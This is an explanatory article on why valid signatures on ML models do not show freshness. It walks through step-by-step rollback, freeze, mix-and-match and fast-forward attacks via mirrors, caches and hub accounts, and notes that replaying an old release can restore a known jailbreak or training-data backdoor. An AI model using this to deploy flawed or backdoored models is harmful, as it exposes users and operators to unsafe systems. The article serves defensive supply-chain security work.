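# Freshness, Rollback and Recall of Signed AI Models

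## What does a signature on a model prove, and what does it leave open?

Model signing attaches a digital signature to a machine-learning model's files so that people who download them can check who published them and whether anyone has changed them since. It grew out of code signing, which does the same for ordinary software. Freshness, rollback and recall are problems that remain after this check succeeds. Freshness concerns whether the download reflects the publisher's most recent decisions about the model. In a rollback, somebody passes off an old release as the current one. In a recall, the publisher tries to stop people from using a bad release.

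Models need signatures because they pass through many hands, and each handover gives an attacker a chance to tamper with them. Developers upload models to public hubs such as Hugging Face and Kaggle, and other people download them, adapt them and build them into applications. Google divides this path into training, adaptation and embedding in an application, and different companies may run each stage. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern et al., 2025) lists problems that have already occurred, including malware on hubs, models that impersonate those of well-known organisations, and 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens with which a stranger could have uploaded files under someone else's name.

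### Files, hashes and manifests

A model artifact is the set of files that make up a distributed model. The largest files contain the weights, the numbers produced by training, and can run to many gigabytes. The artifact also includes a configuration file that describes the network, a tokenizer that splits text into the units the network processes, and often a prompt template that formats conversations for the model. Changing any of these can affect how the model behaves.

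A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit digest. Changing one byte of the file yields an entirely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same digest. To check a file A′ against the original A, its holder computes H(A′) and compares it with the original's digest, d = H(A). If the digests differ, the files differ.

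A digest alone protects little if it travels with the file. Dhekne (2026) notes in *Modelstamp* that an attacker who can replace both the file and its recorded digest can make them match. Modelstamp, a Python tool that checks model files before loading them, therefore offers an optional authentication tag, which it computes from the record and a secret key shared by producer and recipient. Anyone who holds the key can also make a valid tag, so this method suits a single team better than a publisher with thousands of unknown users.

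A digital signature uses two keys. The publisher keeps the private key, which is needed to sign, and gives out the public key, which is enough to check a signature. Signing a message M produces a signature σ = Sign(private key, M). Verify(public key, M, σ) then either accepts or rejects the signature.

For a model, M is the manifest, a list of the files and their hashes. A publisher could sign each file separately, but the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) warns that the files could then get out of sync, and that users would have to fetch and check many signatures. One signature over the manifest covers all the files as a set. Because each file has its own hash, the publisher can compute the hashes in parallel, and a user who needs only some of the files can check only those. This matters for large models. Dhekne measured about 3.3 seconds to verify a one-gibibyte file,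 and at that rate a 100-gibibyte model would take between five and six minutes.

Red Hat's *Model Transparency*, the documentation for its build of the signing library, describes the check in two steps. The software first verifies the signature over the manifest, then hashes the files on disk again and compares the results with the hashes in the manifest. Any mismatch makes the check fail.

### Signing and checking one release

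Suppose a publisher finishes version 1.0 of a language model in January. It signs the model with Sigstore, an open-source project that provides signing services so developers don't have to guard a signing key for years. The procedure below is pieced together from Sigstore's *Security model* and *Taming the Wild West of ML*.

1. The publisher's signing tool generates a fresh pair of keys in memory. The private key never reaches the disk.
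2. An employee, or an automated training job, proves its identity through a provider such as Google or GitHub. Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, then issues a certificate, a signed statement that the new public key belongs to that identity. The certificate lasts only long enough to sign one model.
3. The tool hashes the model's files, builds the manifest and signs it.
4. The tool enters the signature and the certificate in Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, an append-only public record of signing events that anyone can check. Rekor returns a proof that the log includes the entry, and the publisher uploads this proof with the model, the signature and the certificate.
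5. A user downloads everything and runs a verification command, giving the signature file and the identity that ought to have signed. The tool checks the certificate against that identity, the time of signing against the certificate's short life, the signature against the manifest, the proof against the log, and finally the files against their hashes.

IBM's *Signature verification* gives a command for checking the signatures on the company's Granite models. The user types the name of the signature file, an IBM account and the address of IBM's identity provider. No part of the command refers to a version.

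The log is meant to expose false signatures after they are made. Meiklejohn and colleagues trace the idea to Certificate Transparency, a public log of website certificates that followed the 2011 hack of the certificate authority DigiNotar. They stress that an entry in such a log does not guarantee that the logged item is good. A publisher can use the log to notice signatures it never made, but Sigstore warns that misbehaviour by Fulcio or Rekor may go undetected if no third party monitors the logs.

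### Four questions about a download

In March the publisher signs and releases version 1.1. In May its testers find a serious safety flaw in 1.1 that 1.0 did not have. Version 1.1 answers requests for dangerous instructions when they are phrased in a certain way. In June the publisher signs and releases version 1.2, which repairs the flaw, but the signatures on all three versions remain valid.

In July a user downloads version 1.1 of the model from a mirror site and runs the verification command, which succeeds. The user wants to know whether the files are unchanged, who signed them, whether this is the version the publisher now offers, and whether the publisher still endorses it.

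A valid signature proves that the files listed in its manifest are unchanged, but it doesn't cover any other files. Publishers do not always list everything. The attack in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) works through templates and auxiliary files outside the signed set, and it fails if the defender signs the entire release and verifies it at the time of use. The signature also doesn't cover converted copies. Many people run quantized models, which store the weights with fewer bits so that they fit on a home computer, and a third party usually does the conversion. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories in GGUF, a popular format for such copies. None recorded the software environment that an outsider would need to repeat the conversion and compare the result. The obstacle is missing records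 more than technical impossibility, since on four of the repositories they reproduced seven of eight files byte for byte after supplying two missing settings. Still, a user with a quantized copy of version 1.1 cannot check it against the publisher's signature, and if the third party signs its copy, that signature identifies the third party.

A valid signature shows that the holder of the identity the user typed in signed the model. This is strong evidence of who signed it, as long as the user typed in the right identity and nobody has broken into the account behind it. Until recently, users could seldom get this evidence. Hugging Face has long let publishers sign their uploads with their own keys, but the studies that Meiklejohn and colleagues cite put adoption below 2% of the models on the hub. According to the Coalition for Secure AI, the chip maker NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes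 in its own catalogue since March 2025.

The model is no longer the version that the publisher offers, but the signature check cannot reveal this. The computation Verify(public key, manifest, signature) has three inputs, all of which the publisher fixed in March. The release of version 1.2 in June changed none of them, so the check must give the same result in July as it did in March. The Coalition for Secure AI writes that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model. That may well be right about alteration, but a distributor can still choose which of three genuine releases to hand over. Dhekne included a similar case, a replay of old evidence, among eight tests of Modelstamp's limits, and the tool accepted it, as she had specified it would. Modelstamp uses a shared secret where Sigstore uses signatures, but the same reasoning applies to both because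 neither the tag nor the signature depends on later events.

If the signed manifest included a version number, the user in July could be sure of holding version 1.1, but would need a separate, later statement from the publisher to learn that 1.2 exists. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025), which presents the Open Source Security Foundation's format for signing all the files of a model together, mentions the model version among the details that the format might include in future.

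The public transparency log contains the June signature on version 1.2, but it doesn't mark 1.2 as the replacement for 1.1. A user who went through the log by hand might find the June entry, but it would show only that the publisher signed something in June. The verification tool checks only that one particular entry is present and ignores later entries. Google describes the log as ruling out split views, in which different users receive different files, so that everyone gets the exact same model. Meiklejohn and colleagues are more careful, saying that users can be sure of seeing the same model as everyone else *at a given version*. One user's copy of 1.1 and another's copy of 1.2 will both pass the check.

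A signature does not show whether the publisher still stands behind the release. The publisher has known since May that version 1.1 is unsafe, yet the user's check still succeeds. The Coalition for Secure AI says that a signature does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. It recommends that publishers sign further claims along with the files, such as a test score, but those claims describe the publisher's evaluation at the time of signing. If the publisher signed a statement in March that version 1.1 had passed its safety tests, that statement would still verify in July, and it would still be true, since the model did pass the tests that existed in March.

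### Why the signing time does not show freshness

A Sigstore signature comes with a trustworthy date, which is used to check the signing certificate rather than to show whether a release is current. Software that checks a certificate normally rejects one that has expired. As Sigstore's *Timestamps* explains, this means a publisher needs certificates that last for months or years and has to re-sign its artifacts from time to time. Sigstore instead checks whether the certificate was valid at the moment of signing, so it needs reliable evidence of when that was. In the first version of Rekor, the time came from the log's own clock. In the second, according to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, it comes from a separate timestamp service. With either version, a user in July can verify a signature made in March even though its certificate expired in March.

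The date establishes that the signature already existed at that time. Freshness requires evidence that the publisher issued nothing newer between March and July, and no record made in March can contain that evidence.

Signing dates do not establish the order of releases. Suppose that in August the publisher moves to a new company account and signs version 1.0 again under the new identity. The oldest release would then have the most recent signature. Sigstore recommends that the timestamp cover the signature and not the artifact, so the date shows when the files were signed and is a poor guide to their age.

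Under the older arrangement, if a publisher stopped re-signing version 1.1, the signature eventually expired, which gave users a crude and very late warning. Sigstore's signatures stay verifiable indefinitely. This makes old models easier to check but removes that warning, a drawback that Sigstore's documentation does not discuss at length.

### Superseded, withdrawn, recalled

People often say that an old release is "no longer valid", which runs together several different situations.

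A release is superseded when a newer one has replaced it and nobody has declared it unsafe. Version 1.0 has been superseded since March. Someone who still runs it may be missing improvements but has no reason for alarm.

A release is withdrawn when its publisher, or an authority, declares it no longer fit for use or distribution. The publisher could have withdrawn version 1.1 in May, before any repair existed. For the few weeks until the repair, the right advice would have been to avoid the newest release and either go back to 1.0 or wait. Freshness therefore depends on the publisher's latest *statement*, not just on the highest version number. If the publisher instead releases 1.2 in June and never mentions the flaw, users can tell only that 1.1 has been superseded, and many will see no hurry to change.

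A recall is a withdrawal that also tries to take existing copies out of use. Deleting version 1.1 from the hub would stop new downloads there, but a recall also has to try to reach the copies on users' machines, on mirrors and inside products, as well as the quantized and adapted models that other people have made from it.

Revoking a key withdraws trust in the key, not in a particular model. A publisher revokes a signing key, or its certificate, to tell others to stop trusting it, typically because the key may have been stolen. No key was stolen here; the publisher's own staff signed version 1.1 deliberately and with proper authority. If the publisher had used one long-lived key for all its releases, revoking it would have cast doubt on 1.0 and 1.2 as much as on 1.1. With Sigstore there is no key to revoke, because the private key was discarded and the certificate expired soon after signing.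 Sigstore's designers chose short-lived certificates to avoid revocation. A user could stop accepting the publisher's identity, but would then reject the repaired version along with the flawed one.

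## How do rollback and freeze attacks work when every signature is valid?

The user who received version 1.1 in July may have picked a mirror that its owner had not updated since the spring, or the owner may have kept the old version there on purpose. The signature check gives the same result in both cases.

### What the attacker has

The attacker needs to control some point between the publisher and the user. In *A Look In the Mirror*, a study of how Linux computers fetch their software, Cappos, Samuel and colleagues (2008) describe an attacker who can answer a download request with any files, holds copies of old releases with their signatures, and knows of a flaw in at least one of them. The attacker has no signing key and knows of no flaw in the newest release. These assumptions are modest, because many neglected mirrors still carry old releases and publishers' change logs often describe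 their flaws.

Models pass through several points that an attacker could control. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) lists mirrors, registries, proxy servers and the cache on the user's machine, where a substituted file can keep loading while the original repository stays clean. The study focuses on malicious code, but an attacker at any of these points could also supply an old release.

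An attacker could also roll a model back with a stolen hub account. As reddotrocket's *Silent Injection* explains, a program that requests a Hugging Face model without naming a revision gets whatever the repository currently offers. If the publisher signs under a separate identity, a thief with only the hub password cannot sign a new, malicious model but can still make version 1.1 the default download again.

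### A rollback, step by step

Suppose the attacker runs a mirror, and the victim is a company that wants the newest model for its customer-service chatbot.

1. In April the attacker copies version 1.1 from the publisher's page, along with its signature, certificate and log proof.
2. In June the publisher releases version 1.2, and its release notes mention the repaired flaw. The attacker puts the files of 1.1 in a folder labelled 1.2.
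3. In July the company asks the mirror for version 1.2 and receives 1.1 with its March signature.
4. The company's tool compares the certificate with the identity that the company typed in. They match, because the publisher really did sign 1.1.
5. The tool compares the signing time with the certificate's short life. Both date from March, so this check passes too.
6. The tool checks the signature against the manifest and the proof against the transparency log. Both are genuine, and the log still contains the March entry.
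7. The tool hashes the files and compares the results with the manifest. They agree, because the attacker has not changed a single byte.
8. The chatbot loads version 1.1, and the company's records show a successful verification.

The false label goes unnoticed because nothing in this procedure compares the folder's name with the signed files. If the company had pinned its download to the hash of version 1.2, the files would not have matched. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) proposes checking both the hash and the signature in KServe, a platform for running models on clusters of machines. An expected hash catches a stale reference, whereas a signature check alone would let whoever controls the storage substitute an older signed model. But the company first has to get the right hash from a source the attacker doesn't control.

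### A freeze, step by step

A freeze attack keeps the victim on the version it already has. Suppose a second company installed version 1.1 in April, when it was the current release, and runs a script every Monday that checks the mirror for anything newer.

1. In April the mirror returns 1.1. The answer is honest, and every check passes.
2. In May the publisher withdraws 1.1. The attacker does not pass on the notice, and the mirror returns 1.1 again. The signature verifies as before. The script finds that it already has these files and concludes that there is nothing to do.
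3. In June the publisher releases 1.2. The mirror returns 1.1, and the script again reports that the company is up to date.
4. In July nothing has changed, and the company is still running a model that its publisher withdrew two months earlier.

No newer version existed at the time of the withdrawal in step 2, so the attacker had only a warning to hide. A company that receives no warning cannot tell whether the publisher sent one.

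The University of Arizona study *Attacks on Package Managers* describes the same effect on Linux. An earlier version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had a known security flaw on Debian, a Linux distribution. The old package list that included this version still had a valid signature, so a malicious mirror could keep a computer on the flawed version by continuing to send that list.

### What a client can remember

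An obvious defence is for the client, the program that fetches the model, to remember the newest version it has seen and refuse anything older. Let *s* be the number of that version, *c* the number of the publisher's current version, and *v* the number of the version on offer. The client accepts the offer if *v* ≥ *s*. An attacker who holds every old release can therefore succeed with any version for which

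*s* ≤ *v* < *c*.

A client that saw 1.2 in June will refuse both older versions in July, and the attacker can do nothing until the publisher releases 1.3. A client that last saw 1.1 will refuse 1.0, but the attacker can still freeze it at 1.1. For a first-time client, *s* is zero, so the attacker can serve it either old release.

Samuel and Cappos (2009) observe in *Package Managers Still Vulnerable* that a freeze attack is, to a cryptographer, the same as replaying an old message. They named it separately because people tend to think that refusing older versions solves the whole problem. In their view, signed release information must also expire, as it does in The Update Framework (TUF), a specification for secure software updates.

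TUF's *Security* documentation makes the same distinction, defining a rollback as offering files older than those the client has already seen and an indefinite freeze as continuing to offer files the client has already seen. Taken literally, neither definition covers a first-time user who receives version 1.1 in July. That user is no better off than the others, so it makes sense to count any release older than the latest available one as a rollback.

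The comparison also requires a version number that the attacker cannot alter. The model signatures described so far do not guarantee one, so even a client that keeps a complete record of past versions might have nothing reliable to compare.

Model serving makes first-time clients more common than one might expect. Kliukovkin describes the usual arrangement on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. Each new copy of the service downloads the model again from remote storage, because the model isn't kept on the machine. Unless the operator records the last accepted version elsewhere, every new copy starts with *s* equal to zero. A company could run a model for a year and still be in the position of a first-time client each time it adds capacity.

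### Mixed files and inflated version numbers

In a mix-and-match attack, the client receives files that were never released together. Suppose the publisher's repair in version 1.2 adjusts the weights and updates a safety filter, a small separate model that blocks dangerous requests. Several of the publisher's models use the filter, so it has its own package and signature. In July the attacker's mirror supplies the new weights with the March filter, a combination the publisher never tested. The user verifies both packages, and both pass. The new weights rely on the new filter to catch the dangerous phrasing, but the old filter lets it through.

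An old prompt template or tokenizer could cause similar trouble. Suppose the publisher trained version 1.2 with a new marker between the publisher's instructions and the user's text. An old template would leave the marker out, and an old tokenizer might split it into ordinary characters. In either case, the model could fail to distinguish the publisher's instructions from the user's.

*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* tested altered templates and configuration files with unaltered weights. On five recent models, a harmless planted change showed up in 91% to 100% of outputs with no defence in place, and in 75% to 82% when the signature left out the template and configuration. The attacker in that experiment wrote new files instead of reusing old ones, so the results show that such files can strongly affect outputs but don't measure the effect of mixing old and new files.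 That attack works only on parts that the publisher signs separately or not at all, because a shared manifest would expose the swap.

A fast-forward attack exploits the client's record of the highest version number it has accepted. The attacker must be able to issue version numbers that the client trusts, for instance by briefly stealing the relevant key, so controlling a mirror is not enough. Suppose the publisher's latest list of releases is number 12, and the attacker issues one numbered 2,147,483,647, the largest value that fits in a common 32-bit format. The publisher recovers its key and issues number 13, but every client that accepted the attacker's list rejects number 13 as out of date. A scheme without version numbers avoids this attack only because it has no way to detect rollbacks.

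### The 2008 study of package managers

The best evidence that an attacker can get into this position comes from Linux package managers, the programs that install and update software. They download packages from a repository, and volunteers run mirrors that copy the repository to share the load. Cappos and colleagues examined ten package managers: eight for Linux, one for the BSD family of operating systems, and their own research system, Stork. All ten were vulnerable to freeze attacks, and most also accepted information older than what they had already seen.

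They then tested whether a stranger could run an official mirror. They invented a company called Lockdown Hosting, with its own website and a fictitious administrator named Jeremy Martin, and rented a server for $200 a month. They offered mirrors to CentOS, Debian, Fedora, openSUSE and Ubuntu, and all five distributions added them to their official lists. Samuel and Cappos later wrote that the most any of them required was an email. Thousands of computers connected, including some belonging to governments and armed forces. The researchers sent them only genuine, current files and tested the attacks privately on their own machines.

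Many distributions automatically checked for mirrors that had fallen behind. The researchers argued that an attacker could identify the checking computer by its network address and send it current files while sending old ones to everyone else. Fedora let mirror owners ask to serve a particular range of addresses, which would have allowed an attacker to target one organisation.

Of the ten package managers, some signed each package, some signed the metadata that describes the packages, and some signed the root metadata, a single small file that leads to everything else in the repository. The table lists the schemes from weakest to strongest, following Cappos and colleagues' ranking of them as used in practice.

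| What carries the signature | Package managers | What a malicious mirror could get installed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Pacman, ports, Slaktool | Any software the attacker wrote |
| Each package | YUM, urpmi | Any old signed package, including extra ones the user never asked for |
| Package metadata | Portage, Stork | Portage: old versions from different dates; Stork: packages that were all current on one date |
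| Root metadata | APT, APT-RPM, YaST | Packages that were all current on one date |

Signing higher up gives the attacker less freedom because one signature ties many packages to a single date, but the attacker can still choose the date. A malicious mirror would be limited to current packages only if root signatures were combined with protection against replay and freezing. A hub where every publisher signs its own models, with no signed list of what is current, resembles the second row of the table, because the attacker can choose an old version of each model independently of the others.

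To estimate how many computers were at risk, the researchers recorded 13 days of requests to their CentOS mirror. They had data on 58,165 versions of 3,020 packages but no reliable record of which versions had exploitable flaws, so they picked 25 outdated versions at random and treated those as flawed. Over the 13 days, an attacker who could mix versions from different dates could have compromised about 900 clients, while one limited to versions from a single date could have compromised fewer than 500. An attacker who could install arbitrary or additional software could have compromised about four times as many clients as one who could mix versions. The researchers concluded that an attacker could compromise between 150 and 1,500 clients a week with a mirror costing $50 a week.

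These figures show roughly how large the problem was and how the schemes compared, but they are not a count of victims. Most package managers would not replace an installed package with an older one, so a replay worked only on new installations. The researchers could not tell new installations from updates in their logs, so the figures for the stronger schemes are upper limits. The estimate also ignored some distributions' extra protections. But a real attacker would look for flaws in popular packages instead of picking packages at random, and could afford more bandwidth.

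### Debian's reply

Some of Debian's developers and users thought the study overstated the danger. Steinar Gunderson (2008), in *Re: Package management unsafe?*, wrote on a Debian mailing list that the problem had been known for a while and was hard to exploit as long as security updates came from a separate, trusted server. Debian ran such a server itself, and outside mirrors did not copy it. Daniel (2008) recalled in the same discussion that Debian's developers had considered replay when they first added signatures, but had not seen how signing could prevent it. Samuel (2008) answered that replay attacks were well known in general, but that he knew of no earlier widespread warning about package managers.

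A commenter on the news site LWN called the study "Bad research at its best" (DeletedUser32991, 2008, in *Study*). Cappos replied there that the security server did protect most Debian users with default settings, but he listed three gaps. An attacker on the network path could impersonate the server, because the connection did not authenticate it. If the server was unreachable, a mirror could replay old security updates. Users who ran a popular tool for finding a fast mirror were likely to remove the security server from their settings without noticing.

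The objection was therefore valid for Debian, which had a second source that the mirror's owner did not control. That source provided most of the protection. A model user who gets everything from one mirror has no such source.

Debian also changed its software, though slowly. Palfrader (2008), in *preventing replay attacks against the security archive*, reported that the project still had very little defence against this kind of attack and suggested adding an expiry date, called Valid-Until, to the signed file that describes a release. Some developers objected that releases do not expire. Thijs (2008) replied that the date would apply only to the claim that the release was still the latest, so Debian could re-sign the same file with a new date even if nothing else had changed.

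Within days Debian was issuing files with an expiry date seven days ahead, but the dates had no effect until apt, its package manager, checked them. In January 2009 a developer described the attack as not "exactly grave" (Lyubimkin, 2009), and the release team preferred to wait until after the next major release. The project marked Palfrader's report as fixed that month. But in June 2010 Joey Hess, a Debian developer, wrote in *Re: A Look In the Mirror* (2010) that he had searched a later version of apt and found no mention of the expiry field. *Package managers vulnerable to replay and endless data attacks* (Cappos, 2008), a report filed in July 2008, stayed open until April 2011, when a developer closed it with the words "Release files can expire now."

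### What an old model is worth to an attacker

In the Linux study, the attacker wanted an old package because it had a known flaw that would give control of the computer. With an old model, the most obvious gain is a known jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past the model's refusals. Version 1.1 has one, which the publisher fixed in 1.2. An attacker who only wants dangerous answers can run 1.1 at home without deceiving anyone. A rollback is useful when the attacker wants someone else's system, such as a public chatbot connected to customer records, to run 1.1.

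A known backdoor would be more useful to an attacker. Suppose someone tampered with the training data of version 1.1 so that a secret phrase made the model ignore its instructions, and the publisher found and removed the backdoor in 1.2. A rollback to 1.1 would restore it without the attacker having to break into the publisher again. The signature on 1.1 would be genuine, because the publisher signed that version before discovering the tampering.

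The old release may also lack a safeguard that the publisher added later. The oldest release is not always the attacker's best choice. In the example, version 1.0 does not have the flaw, so the attacker would choose 1.1. Rolling the victim back also achieves little if the current release is no better, for example if the same jailbreak works on 1.2.

Nobody appears to have publicly documented a rollback or freeze attack on a model hub. This is weak reassurance, since the victim of a successful attack would see only valid signatures. It is also to be expected at present, because few models on the hubs are signed, and an attacker who can replace an unsigned model has no reason to replay an old one. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a more direct method. When the owner of a Hugging Face account deletes it, someone else can register the same name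 and put a malicious model at the old address, where existing software will still look for the original. Checking the model against the original publisher's signing identity would expose the substitution, so replaying an old release becomes attractive once users make such checks routinely.

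## Do today's model signing tools and hubs notice an old release?

The main signing tools for models do not check whether a release is still current. A few settings let users refuse an older version, but only if they already know which version to ask for. None of the tools shows whether a publisher has withdrawn a model.

### What the signature covers

The model-signing library is the reference implementation of OMS. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the description that accompanies the library's October 2025 release, the signed statement has three parts:

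- a list of file paths, each with the file's digest;
- a fixed label for the type of statement, which ends in "v1.0";
- a dictionary of further fields, which the developers hope to fill with information from the model card, the document in which a publisher describes a model.

The label gives the version of the signature format, not the model, so it would be the same for versions 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 of the publisher's model. The description mentions no version number for the model, no expiry date and no pointer to a later release.

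The further fields could hold a version number. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (April 2025) described the format as flexible enough to embed one, but this was still a plan in June, when Maruseac and colleagues wrote, and in the October description.

A version field would also be of little use without a rule for comparing versions, and the library has none.

The signature also leaves out the model's history. Hugging Face stores each model in a Git repository, which records changes to the files, so a copy can include a hidden folder of earlier versions. Sigstore instructs signers to delete this folder, and the library skips Git files by default. This is sensible because the history does not affect how the model runs, but a user with only the signed files cannot tell where version 1.1 falls in the sequence of releases.

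Signatures made through Sigstore include a dated log entry. But Red Hat explains that a publisher who signs with a bare key attaches only the public key, so the user gets no reliable signing date.

### Version 1.1 in July

Suppose the user from the earlier example runs the library's verification command on version 1.1 in July. The table shows the result of each test and what would have made it fail.

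| Test | Result for version 1.1 | What would make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Signature over the statement | Pass | Any change to the signed statement |
| Signer's identity and identity provider | Pass | A signature from another account |
| Signing time against the certificate's life | Pass, since both date from March | A signature made after the certificate expired |
| Proof of the log entry | Pass | A signature that the log does not contain |
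| File hashes | Pass | A changed or missing file |
| Is this the current version? | No such test | |
| Has the publisher withdrawn it? | No such test | |

Red Hat demonstrated the file test on one of IBM's Granite models. Its engineers signed the model, deleted the small configuration file and ran the check again. The check failed.

The command does not name the model, and Sigstore notes that one verification setup can work for many models. A mirror could therefore return a different model by the same publisher, such as a small one in place of a large one. The user would probably notice that from the download size, but an old version of the right model usually has the same size and file names as the new one.

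A publisher that watches the transparency log for signatures it didn't make would not notice a rollback either, because the attacker reuses the March signature and adds no new log entry.

### The Kubernetes operator

A company that runs many copies of a model will want the check to run automatically. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces the Model Validation Operator, a Kubernetes add-on that does this. Sigstore announced it as an early prototype and describes it as alpha software.

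An administrator writes a short record containing the locations of the model and its signature, the verification method, and the expected signer's identity and identity provider. The administrator then labels each pod (the unit in which Kubernetes runs a program) that uses the model. When Kubernetes creates a labelled pod, the operator adds a small container that runs first and verifies the model with the same signing library. If verification fails, the pod does not start.

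Version 1.1 passes this check, and the record has no field for a model version. However, the signer's identity can include a version indirectly. When an automated job on GitHub signs a model, the identity in the certificate is the address of the file that defines the job, followed by the branch or tag from which it ran. In one of Sigstore's two examples, the identity ends in a version tag. If the publisher ran its signing job from a new tag for each release, the identity would end in 1.1 in the March certificate and 1.2 in the June certificate. An administrator who required the June identity would reject version 1.1 even though its signature is genuine.

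This depends on how the publisher works. The tag belongs to the job's definition, so a publisher that uses a shared job from another repository would get that repository's tag. Sigstore's other example uses an email address, which would be the same for every release. The administrator also has to learn about version 1.2 from somewhere else and edit the record by hand. Until then, the operator would accept 1.1 and reject 1.2.

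The operator verifies a model only when Kubernetes creates the pod. A pod that started in April would keep running version 1.1 after the publisher withdrew it in May. If the pod crashed in July, its replacement would pass the same check and load the same model. Sigstore plans to add earlier checks and cluster-wide policies. Such a policy could set a minimum version, but the published plans do not mention old or withdrawn releases.

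### What the guidance leaves to the user

Sigstore's developers acknowledge that users need more than a valid signature. Their *Threat Model* lists questions that every user's policy should answer, including how to handle revocation. It suggests that a small organisation might accept signatures from one fixed party and keep a blocklist of revoked artifacts. An organisation that put the digest of version 1.1 on such a list in May would be protected from then on. But Sigstore does not supply the list, so the organisation would first have to learn that the version had been withdrawn.

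Sigstore recommends distributing its own keys through TUF, so that a client will notice if somebody serves old keys or blocks new ones. This protection does not extend to the models that people sign with Sigstore, because Sigstore's threat model leaves artifact storage out of scope.

The Coalition for Secure AI mentions "version integrity attacks" at the start of its paper on signing, as one of the traditional risks of software distribution, but the rest of the paper includes no defence against old releases, no expiry dates and no procedure for revoking a signature.

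Its advice on incidents is general and mostly retrospective. If a model turns out to be biased, auditors can follow the signed claims about its origins to find the data or processing step responsible. If a publisher has made a false claim, users can trust that publisher's identity less. Neither measure fits version 1.1 well. The publisher made no false claim, and users need to keep trusting its identity to accept the repair.

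The Coalition also proposes three maturity levels for model signing. At the second level, signatures link each derived model to the one it came from. An organisation would still have to learn of the withdrawal some other way, but it could then search its collection for everything built on version 1.1, which would make a recall much easier to carry out.

The most useful recommendation for detecting old releases is that organisations set their own deployment policy and verify models immediately before loading them. The policy can include rules about things the signature does not cover. The Coalition's example is a ban on pickle files, which can run code when opened. The same policy could include a minimum version number or a blocklist.

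The Coalition also notes that other parties can attach their own signed claims to a model. A publisher could in principle sign a later claim that version 1.1 is withdrawn. But an attacker who controls the mirror could leave that claim out, and the user would have no reason to expect it.

### Branches, tags and fixed hashes

Users have to choose a version before any signature check, and the way hubs name versions affects what they receive. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hugging Face has over 2.1 million models, all in Git repositories.

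Git can identify a version by branch name, commit hash or tag. A branch name such as "main" always points to the latest upload on that branch. A commit hash is a 40-character string that Git computes from the files and their history, so it always refers to the same version. A tag is a label such as "v1.1" that publishers can move to another version but normally don't.

If the user does not specify a version, Hugging Face's Python library fetches the "main" branch. A program written in February that asks for the publisher's model would get version 1.0 that month, version 1.1 after March and version 1.2 after June, without anyone changing the program. This keeps users up to date as long as the publisher maintains the branch and the hub correctly reports which version "main" points to. The hub does not sign that report. An encrypted connection protects it in transit, but gives no protection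 if an attacker controls the hub or a mirror that the user has chosen.

Users who follow a moving branch also aren't told why it changed. When the publisher uploads version 1.2 in June, users who follow "main" receive it just as they would receive a spelling correction in the model card, so those who have built products on version 1.1 do not learn that they should replace it urgently.

Some publishers distribute models through container registries, which store packaged programs for Docker and Kubernetes and use a similar system. A publisher can move a tag from one package to another, but a digest always identifies the same package. If the user specifies neither, Docker pulls the package tagged "latest". This is an ordinary tag, and it points to the newest version only if the publisher keeps it up to date.

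A fixed name gives stronger protection in a container registry than on Hugging Face. A container client that requests a manifest by digest hashes the manifest it receives and rejects a mismatch. Hugging Face's library requests a version by its commit hash but does not check the downloaded files against that hash. A user who distrusts the mirror therefore also needs reliable file hashes. The signature file for version 1.2, obtained from another source, would provide them, and the files of version 1.1 would not match.

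### Caches, offline mode and mirrors

Hugging Face's library caches downloaded models on the user's machine. It stores each version under its commit hash and records which commit each branch pointed to when it last checked. When a program requests "main", the library looks up the current commit on the hub and downloads any missing files. If it cannot reach the hub, it loads the recorded version.

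Falling back to the cached copy lets programs keep working when the network fails, but it also makes a freeze attack very easy. An attacker who can block the connection to Hugging Face does not need a mirror or a copy of the old release, because the user's own cache supplies version 1.1.

Users can also stop the library from contacting the hub by switching on its offline mode, which is common on machines without internet access. The user has then chosen to freeze the model, and somebody has to bring in updates by other means. Another setting replaces the hub's address with that of a mirror, which organisations use to save bandwidth or work around slow connections. The mirror's operator then controls which version "main" points to, and so could roll users back to an older one.

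Kubernetes has different defaults for containers. If a pod specifies "latest" or no tag, Kubernetes checks the registry each time it starts the container, and the container does not start if the registry does not respond. An attacker who blocks the connection can cause an outage, but cannot quietly keep a new container on the old version. For any other tag, Kubernetes uses the copy already on the machine if there is one.

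When a publisher moves a tag, the second rule can leave machines with different packages under the same version number. Suppose the publisher repaired version 1.1 in June without changing its number and pointed the tag "1.1" to the repaired package. A machine that already held the flawed package would keep it, while a new machine would download the repaired one, and both would report running 1.1.

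Ollama, a program for running language models on a personal computer, identifies models by name and tag, as container tools do. Its run command downloads a model if it is missing and otherwise uses the local copy. The user has to run a separate download command to get a repaired version under the same tag.

### The price of pinning

Pinning protects against some of these problems and worsens others. Consider three companies that use the publisher's model.

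The first company follows "main", so it receives the flawed version 1.1 in March and the repaired version 1.2 in June. If a thief takes over the publisher's hub account in August and makes 1.1 the default again, the company goes back to the flawed model without noticing.

The second pinned version 1.0 in February, so it avoids the flaw and the thief cannot affect it. It also misses every improvement since January, although that may be an acceptable trade-off for a predictable product.

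The third company pinned version 1.1 in April after testing it thoroughly. Neither the thief nor the publisher can change which model it loads. The May withdrawal and the June repair do not change the pinned hash, so the company keeps loading the flawed model. If the files are already in its cache, Hugging Face's library does not need to contact the hub, so the company would not see a warning posted there.

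The publisher could delete version 1.1 from the hub. The third company would then get an error the next time it tried to download the model to a new machine, and someone might investigate. Its existing machines would carry on as before.

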